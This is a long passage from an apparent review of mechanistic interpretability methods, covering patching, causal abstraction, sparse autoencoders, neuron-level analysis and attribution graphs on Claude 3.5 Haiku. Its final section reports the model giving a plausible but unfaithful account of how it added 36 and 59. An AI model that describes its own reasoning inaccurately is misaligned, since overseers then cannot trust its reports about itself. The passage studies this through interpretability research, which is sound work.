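A circuit's score can also be high because the test includes more than the circuit. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, not just those they claim to have found. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

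Even a consistent method may not show what happens when two parts change together. Suppose the output is either a + b or a + b + ab, where a and b are the outputs of two unconnected heads and both are 0 in the normal run. Setting only one of them to 1 gives an output of 1 under both formulas, but setting both to 1 gives 2 under the first and 3 under the second. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) calculates how much patching one place at a time leaves untested. For simple linear connections and formulas with terms up to the third power, this is 30% of the dimensions of the space of possible formulas with two places and 71% with five.

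They propose measuring the interaction directly. If A and B are the heads' normal outputs and A′ and B′ the replacements, the test is whether

[y(A′, B′) − y(A′, B)] − [y(A, B′) − y(A, B)]

is close to zero. In other words, replacing B should have the same effect whether or not A has changed. When Kadu and colleagues changed an S-inhibition head in the indirect-object circuit, the effect of replacing a name mover's output changed by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run. This supports one link in the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, though Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory and it covers only this pair of groups.

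### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching locates the components that matter, but an explanation must also include what they compute. Causal abstraction is a way to test a claim about that computation. The researcher writes down an algorithm, pairs each of its variables with part of the network, and makes the same replacement in the algorithm and the network. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, their outputs should agree.

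*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which the input has four items and the answer is "true" if both pairs match (the first two items and the last two) or if neither does. One candidate algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (P) and whether the second pair matches (Q), then checks whether P equals Q. For the input circle, circle, star, star, both P and Q are true, so the answer is "true". For circle, square, star, moon, both are false, so the answer is also "true". Copying only P from the second run into the first makes P false while Q stays true, so the algorithm answers "false".

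The researcher then copies the part of the activation that supposedly holds P from the second run into the first. If the network also answers "false", the test succeeds. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary patch, because neither input produces that answer by itself. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the predicted answer.

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers may first have to find the right part of the activation. Distributed alignment search does this by training a map φ that re-expresses the activation in new coordinates, some of which stand for P. Researchers replace the values of those coordinates, then use the inverse of φ to turn the result back into an ordinary activation. φ is usually linear and works like a rotation. Training adjusts φ until the altered network gives the answers that the algorithm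 predicts. Relying on training brings reverse-engineering closer to trained explanation, because a flexible enough map might learn to produce the right answers without finding anything the network uses.

### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation of a network can pass these tests. Zhong and colleagues' clock and pizza algorithms described different networks, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found thousands of incompatible explanations of a single network. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

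Several interpretations can fit even a single neuron. Suppose its activation is the sum of two inputs, each 0 or 1, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts both 1 and 2 as "on", but AND if only 2 counts. Later neurons may rule out one interpretation, but both often remain possible, and the number of possible interpretations multiplies with each neuron.

Starting from an algorithm did not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and looked for ways to align each with the network. They found 159 alignments that scored 100% on interchange interventions, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one.

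Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. Researchers could prefer the smallest circuit, but in the experiments size did not single out one explanation. A difference of one neuron also seems a poor reason to choose one algorithm over another. Larger models perform many tasks at once, so fewer explanations may fit them. Training the small networks on more tasks did reduce the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks. Researchers could also accept any explanation that predicts and controls the network's behaviour. That may be enough for an engineer, but two such explanations could still predict different results for a change that no one has tried. Gross and colleagues' method of ranking explanations by proof length could help to choose between them, but it requires a formal definition of the correct answer.

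*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that explanations cannot be unique because each depends on a chosen level of detail. For example, a circuit is a valid but useless interpretation of itself. This is true, but it does not address the finding by Méloux and colleagues that explanations contradicted one another even at a fixed level of detail.

Some differences between circuits do not reflect a real disagreement. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters (learned numbers) as the models repeated a word that had followed the same words earlier in the text. Circuits found with rare words looked different from those found with common words, but each worked on the other kind of word. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the word-frequency groups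 achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with words of the same frequency also gave different circuits. The differences apparently arose because some connections were interchangeable and each search found only some of them, while the models seemed to do the same computation for every group. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the method distinguished the circuits.

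That finding is about which connections belong to the circuit, so it doesn't show whether one circuit has several interpretations. It also covers only narrow tasks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected neurons in language models from three families as they answered ordinary questions. Alternative groups of neurons were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

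### When the map is too flexible

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ may be any reversible function, however complicated, then causal abstraction can perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The proof assumes that every layer preserves all the information about the input, that each layer has some activation that leads to each possible answer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input from the activation, compute what the algorithm would do and select an activation that produces the required answer. Because such a map contains the algorithm itself, a perfect match does not show that the network uses that algorithm.

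They showed that such maps can also be learned in practice. On the indirect-object task, they tested an algorithm with one variable, the order in which the two names appear. A non-linear map reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On the matching-pairs task, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the first, which would normally suggest that the variables were no longer present in a usable form. With non-linear maps, the difference disappeared.

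One response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of these maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. But the restriction works only if the network stores the variable linearly, and there is good evidence that networks store some information in other ways. A poor linear result could therefore mean that the algorithm is wrong or that the map is too simple. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model on the task itself, so even they may learn some of the answers.

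Researchers can also check a map by testing it on new inputs. The non-linear map failed on the indirect-object task when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, which suggests that it had memorised the training names. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn the perfect map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. But in the main experiments the maps worked on unseen examples of the same kind, even for random networks. Researchers therefore have to choose test inputs that differ from the training inputs in the right way, and there is no general rule for doing that.

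### A direction that the network does not use

Linear maps can mislead even when they consist of a single direction. To patch along a direction v of length 1, a researcher changes only that part of the activation:

h(x) + [v·h(x′) − v·h(x)] v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how changing activations can succeed for the wrong reason. Its example is a toy network that copies a number x. The network has three hidden units, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃. Only h₃ carries the number to the output. h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but never changes.

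Now let v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines only the first two units. For x = 1 and x′ = 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along v gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch produces this output by using the difference between the inputs in h₁ to switch on h₂, a route that the network never uses by itself. From the output alone, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network stores the number along v.

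Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the indirect-object circuit. Patching along this direction still affected the output as if the direction stored the position of the names. They also found a direction in the residual stream that seemed to store this information, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the circuit. To detect misleading directions, they split v into a part that changes the output of the next weights and a part that doesn't, then repeat the patch with only the first part. If the effect largely disappears, they regard the direction as an illusion.

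Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of distributed alignment search, object to the test in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply it to v = (0, 0, 1), the unit that actually carries the number. The readable part of v is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction fails the test. However, Makelov and colleagues' code stretches the readable part to length 1, and patching along the stretched direction gives the full 5. Wu and colleagues expected the stretching to strengthen their objection, but here it removes the objection. The misleading direction has the same readable part once stretched, so it would pass too. On this toy network, neither version of the test distinguishes the correct direction from the misleading one.

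Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. The patches in the MLP layers produced the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, although the unpatched model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had measured the average change in the scores, which can be large even if the answer rarely changes. Wu and colleagues see the low accuracy as a failure to find any structure, and report accuracies of around 85% in their own work on another model.

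They also reject the word "illusion", since a route that a patch can activate is a real property of the network. Finding such a route is enough for someone who only wants to control the model, but it doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer, because the route was inactive when the model gave it.

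## Choosing the units: neurons, sparse features or simpler networks

Researchers have to decide what counts as a part of a network before they can patch or ablate one. To explain the network, they also need parts whose functions a person can describe. Wang and colleagues could describe an algorithm for the indirect-object task because individual attention heads had recognisable functions, such as copying a name. They had no such descriptions for anything inside the MLPs.

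The obvious unit inside an MLP is the neuron. An MLP has two sets of weights with a non-linear function between them, and the function's outputs are the neurons' activations. If each neuron responded to one recognisable property, researchers could name the neurons one at a time.

Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. The most famous example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked worse. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that when Anthropic researchers had neurons from a small language model rated in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

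### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, but the network needs to record three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it is legal and whether it contains computer code. It can give them three directions, 120° apart:

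- French: (1, 0)
- legal: (−0.5, 0.87)
- code: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activation by that feature's direction, adds up the products and replaces negative results with zero. A French novel gives the activation (1, 0). The three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. A French contract has two features, whose directions add up to (0.5, 0.87). The readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features register at half strength. If all three features are present, they cancel out and every reading is zero.

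The scheme therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. If each is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others, only about 1% of the texts with any of them have more than one. If each is present in half of all texts, that share rises to 57%. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a space with more dimensions has room for many more features.

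Neither number in this activation means anything by itself. The first is −0.5 for legal texts and also for code, so a researcher who studied only that number would find it polysemantic. "Toy Models of Superposition", a 2022 paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, showed that small networks do learn arrangements like this one. It also cautioned that it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

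A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other possible causes of polysemanticity. The simplest is that the features don't line up with the neurons. If two features have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), the first neuron responds to both, even though the features are perpendicular and so don't interfere with each other.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

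If features overlap, researchers have to find their directions before they can name them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that they train for this purpose. It processes an activation h in three steps:

1. The encoder computes f = ReLU(W(h − b) + c), where W, b and c are learned. W has one row per feature, and there are usually many more features than numbers in h.
2. The result f is the sparse code. Most of its entries are zero, and the others give the strengths of the active features.
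3. The decoder multiplies each active feature's strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results, plus b, to get ĥ, an approximation of h.

Training adjusts both halves to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active features, weighted by λ. The feature directions have a fixed length because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the directions to compensate.

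In the example, the penalty leads the SAE to the right directions. The SAE could rebuild the activation for a legal text, (−0.5, 0.87), from one feature pointing left and another pointing up, but their strengths would add up to 1.37. A single feature in the legal direction needs a strength of only 1. The penalty also makes the SAE understate a feature's strength, even when it has found exactly the right direction. For the French novel with λ = 0.2, the loss is (1 − f)² + 0.2f, which is lowest at f = 0.9 instead of the true strength of 1. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the strongest features.

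The loss rewards a short and accurate description of h. It does not measure whether the later layers use the features in that description, so researchers have to check this separately by ablating or patching the features.

### Labelling the features

A trained SAE provides thousands or millions of features identified only by number. To label one, researchers run the language model on a large collection of texts, pick out the passages where the feature is most active, and ask a person or another language model what the passages have in common. Researchers label neurons the same way.

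Researchers score a label by giving it to a model that has not seen the activations. In a simulation test, the model predicts the feature's activation at each token of new passages, and the score measures how closely the predictions match the actual activations. In a detection test, the model only predicts which passages activate the feature. When OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of a GPT-2 model in 2023, the labels explained more than half of the variance for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Many researchers took such results as evidence that neurons were unreadable, although a low score can also mean that the label is bad.

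Labels based on the strongest activations can miss what a neuron does. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to sea voyages and steam engines. An automated tool reported unrelated functions for it because the tool looked only at the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a neuron in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B that raises the score of "John" for questions about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description does not mention John.

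The results of a detection test also depend on the comparison passages. If a neuron responds to Colorado and the other passages are random, the vague label "American places" will score almost as well as the correct one. Including passages about Utah would lower the vague label's score, because they fit that label but don't activate the neuron.

### Evidence against relying on SAEs

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt absent from its training data. No single SAE feature was enough. A probe on about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. A linear probe trained on ĥ, the SAE's reconstruction, also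 did worse on new kinds of prompt than a probe on the original activations. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that SAEs have also done worse than simple baselines on AxBench, which tests methods for detecting concepts in language models and steering the models with them.

A probe can succeed with information that the network never uses, so SAE features can lose to a probe and still be faithful. The result for ĥ is stronger evidence against SAEs as explanations, because it shows that they discarded information about the concept the researchers were looking for.

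Other measurements suggest that SAEs lose a lot of information. Replacing h with ĥ during a run makes the language model worse at predicting the next word. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a model as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the conversion to computing power is hard to get right and that SAEs could be useful anyway. Researchers who build circuits from SAE features usually add the difference h − ĥ back as an "error" part, which keeps the model's output unchanged but has no label.

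SAEs also miss concepts that the model knows. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) found features for only about 60% of them in an SAE with 34 million features trained on the model. The sparsity penalty can also create gaps in what a feature detects, which researchers call absorption. For example, if an SAE has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short", it can reduce the penalty by activating only the second on "short". The first feature then has an exception that its label doesn't mention.

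In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, a test much like the one Adebayo and colleagues had applied to saliency maps. Automated label scores were similar to those for trained transformers. A likely reason is that even a random network gives each word its own embedding, so an SAE can find a feature for "Paris" and a language model can label it correctly, although the feature reflects the text and nothing the network has learned. High label scores alone therefore can't show that an SAE has found parts of a learned algorithm.

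### The case for neurons

The alternative to a better SAE may be to return to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the MLP's outputs, after the second set of weights has mixed all the neurons together. The non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect a neuron to have its own meaning, but no reason to expect this of a single number in the mixed output.

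They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". Each neuron's score was the change in its activation between the singular and plural versions of the sentence, multiplied by the gradient of the difference between the two verbs' scores. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons, mean-ablated the rest and measured how much of the model's preference remained.

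Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features. Computing the gradient with RelP, a method that holds the non-linear parts of the network at their values for the current prompt, closed the gap with SAE features. About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were then enough to control its choice of verb. A circuit of about 200 neurons kept almost all of the model's verb preference, and removing those neurons eliminated almost all of it. Because neurons are part of the model, these circuits need no error term.

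Agreement circuits can be smaller still. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found one with 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1b, a small open model. It did nearly as well as a set with about 6,000 times as many neurons. Another attention head and neurons that respond to prepositions also carry information about grammatical number, so the paper does not call the circuit the complete mechanism.

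A small circuit may still be hard to read. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made the stronger claim in October 2026 that most neurons can be read directly. He helped discover the original polysemantic neurons and now thinks that he and others misread them. In recent language models a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he calls each sign a pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He presents these claims as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

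He attributes the messy cases to neurons expanding from one function to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". That phrase does not contain "iy", so only someone who had watched the neuron develop would see the connection. He now says the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape that both have, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of a report in MIT Technology Review.

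A weakness of this reinterpretation is that an inventive observer can find something in common between many pairs of things. Cammarata's experiments with image models are better evidence. He retrained InceptionV1 with modern improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% of those in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks use superposition when they have too few neurons, neurons in the smallest versions should have responded to unrelated things. Instead, they responded to broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds.

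Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mostly found copies of existing neurons in Cammarata's experiments, according to a summary by Africa (2026) in *David Africa's Shortform*. If that holds more widely, it would help explain why Arora and colleagues found SAE features and neurons equally sparse.

### How much the neuron results establish

Several researchers were unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Nanda found it interesting but did not think it greatly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

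In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presented more detailed evidence from Goodfire on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model splits each MLP into many small ones, called experts, and uses a router to choose a few of them for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neurons raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role in the model's circuits or one role that mattered far more than the rest, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some are truly polysemantic.

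They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. A judge model used them to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this was an easier test than the other two. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions evidently captured something the neurons respond to.

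The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the measurement on 23 open models. Tigges and colleagues had left an always-active expert intact and excluded its neurons from their count. With those neurons included, they had kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although 12% would have been enough with a better ranking. The reply then counted how many neurons each model needed per token when all were allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss.

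| Model family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

A full account of one token involves a smaller share of the neurons in larger models (21.5% in the largest Gemma 3, compared with 37.9% in the smallest) but a larger number. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, the account for the largest Gemma 3 would include 286,000 neurons. The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found explain one choice between two verbs, which is a much narrower task.

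Shone and Dunlap tested for polysemanticity by examining what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, so one that served two unrelated concepts should often add both at once. They found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent something related to the fact. A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used neurons to detect harmful text. Neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind had found much the same weakness in SAEs. Neurons have the advantage of needing no extra training.

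Superposition may still occur elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not among the neurons, where overlapping features would cause too much noise. The relative sizes of the two support this view. In Llama 3.1 8B, 459,000 neurons write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. The stream has room for at most 4,096 perpendicular directions, so the neurons' outputs must overlap. There is less evidence that networks also compute with overlapping features. A toy network with 50 neurons seemed to compute 100 separate functions, but Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced its success to the way its residual stream mixed the inputs.

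Some researchers still defend superposition. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) treat it as the starting point for a theory of both artificial and biological networks, and recommend separating the features with sparse coding, the family of methods that includes SAEs. The two sides may partly be describing different parts of the network. A researcher who wants to name what an MLP computes can now reasonably start with its neurons, but the residual stream has no neurons, so SAEs or something like them are still needed there.

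### Training networks with few connections

A third option is to train a network that is easier to reverse-engineer. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which limited the network's ability to spread one calculation over many neurons.

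They trained these models on Python code and gave them simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while it could still do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same loss.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head much later in the network uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark. It then copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where that output determines which mark the model writes. A reader can follow this algorithm from one connection to the next, which is rarely possible in an ordinary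 language model.

These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because current chips are designed to multiply matrices with few zeros. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models offered a better trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while leading language models have many billions. The circuits also explain only the sparse network, and an ordinary model might do the same task differently. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained maps between the activations of a sparse model and those of an ordinary one, but their results so far are preliminary.

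## Tracing one answer through a production language model

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for explaining a model already in use, which training a new network with few connections does not do. The method leaves the model unchanged and trains a readable substitute for its MLPs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features caused other features and which caused the output.

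### A readable substitute for the MLPs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes an activation, but not what an MLP does with it. If researchers train one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, the MLP's non-linear function still lies between the two sets of features. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output from a few active features, so researchers can replace the MLP with it.

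Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If hₗ is the residual stream at layer l, the features at that layer are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ hₗ)

where Eₗ is a set of learned weights and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output at layer 3, for example, is

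ŷ₃ = D₁₃ a₁ + D₂₃ a₂ + D₃₃ a₃

where D₁₃ turns layer-1 features into their contribution to layer 3. Training works as it does for an SAE, except that the error is measured between the predicted and real MLP outputs at every layer.

Letting features span layers makes the graphs shorter. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced all those features to ones in the first layer.

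The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so it missed a substantial part of what the MLPs computed. These errors build up from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in a smaller, 18-layer model, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original model got right, but without much confidence.

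To study a single prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model. They first run the original model and record how far each transcoder prediction is from the real MLP output. As with SAEs, they add these differences back, here as unlabelled error nodes. They also record the attention patterns, which determine how much each head reads from each earlier token, and the divisors that keep the model's activations at a standard size, and they hold both fixed.

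Researchers construct the local replacement model to give exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for the given input, since the error terms are specific to that input.

### Building and simplifying the graph

With these values fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features. The edge from a source s to a target t is

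edge(s → t) = aₛ · wₛₜ

where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ adds up all the routes from s to t that do not pass through another feature. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from a Texas feature, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from a feature that promotes capitals, and 0.2 from an error node. Its total input is 2.5, and Texas supplies 60% of it.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers keep only the most influential parts of the graph. They convert each node's incoming edges into shares, ignoring their signs, and multiply the shares along every path to the output. If Texas supplies 0.6 of the Austin feature's input, and that feature supplies half the input to the score of "Austin", Texas has an influence of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 along that path. Its total influence is the sum over all its paths. Pruning usually removes about 90% of the nodes,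 with a 20% reduction in the share of behaviour that the graph explains.

The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes. Researchers label the features and group those with the same role by hand. For example, one prompt activated three features for the word "digital" in different contexts, but they mattered only because the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this work. For the Claude study, Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before testing them, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

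### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then finding its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both a main path through Texas and a shortcut that bypassed it. On the main path, Dallas features activated Texas features, while features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. Together, the Texas and capital groups activated features that promote "Austin". On the shortcut, the Dallas features connected directly to the Austin features.

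Lindsey and colleagues tested the main path in the original model by inhibiting one group at a time, setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened the features that promote capitals but not the Texas features. When they inhibited the group that promotes capitals, the model's answer was no longer a capital.

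They then replaced the intermediate step. They identified a group of features for California from the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". When they inhibited the Texas group and activated the California group on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is better evidence than the inhibition tests. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of the state that the researchers substituted. The swap shows that the model can use a representation of the state to find the capital, but not how much the shortcut contributes when nobody interferes. Some other swaps required stronger changes, particularly when the substitute was not a US state.

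### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for adding two-digit numbers is less familiar. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph had two main kinds of pathway:

- One estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for a total near 92.
- The other finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for totals ending in 5.

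The numbers ending in 5 around this estimate are 85, 95 and 105. The closest to 92 is 95, which is the correct answer.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs such entries before it can represent the total. A feature adds up the signals from its inputs and activates if the sum exceeds a threshold. To detect all pairs that add up to 5, it would have to activate for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But the pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs, so their signals have the same combined total. At least one of these pairs must therefore also exceed the threshold, although neither adds up to 5.

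They tested the pathways by reversing the sign of selected activations. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 made the model answer 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. Suppressing those for 9 gave 91, although the answer should have been 92 if the model had treated both numbers as ending in 6. When they suppressed the table entry for 6 and 9, the model's answers spread over five numbers, as expected if the size pathway still works but the last digit is missing.

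The table entry is also active outside arithmetic. It helps predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The entry therefore seems to do the same job in text that contains no explicit sum.

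A table may still be an artificial way to describe this computation. In their introduction to a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses that other methods need to confirm. The review notes evidence that transformers represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry, somewhat like the small networks that add modulo 113. Transcoders can "shatter" such a shape into separate features, because training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry.

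### The model's description of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers computed a graph for this version of the question and found the same features as before. The model had estimated the size of the sum and looked up its last digit, with no sign of a carried 1.

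The explanation is plausible but, judging by the graph, not faithful. It is right that the last digit comes from 6 and 9, but wrong about how the model finds the tens. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the answers were right. Neither process rewarded it for describing its own pathways.

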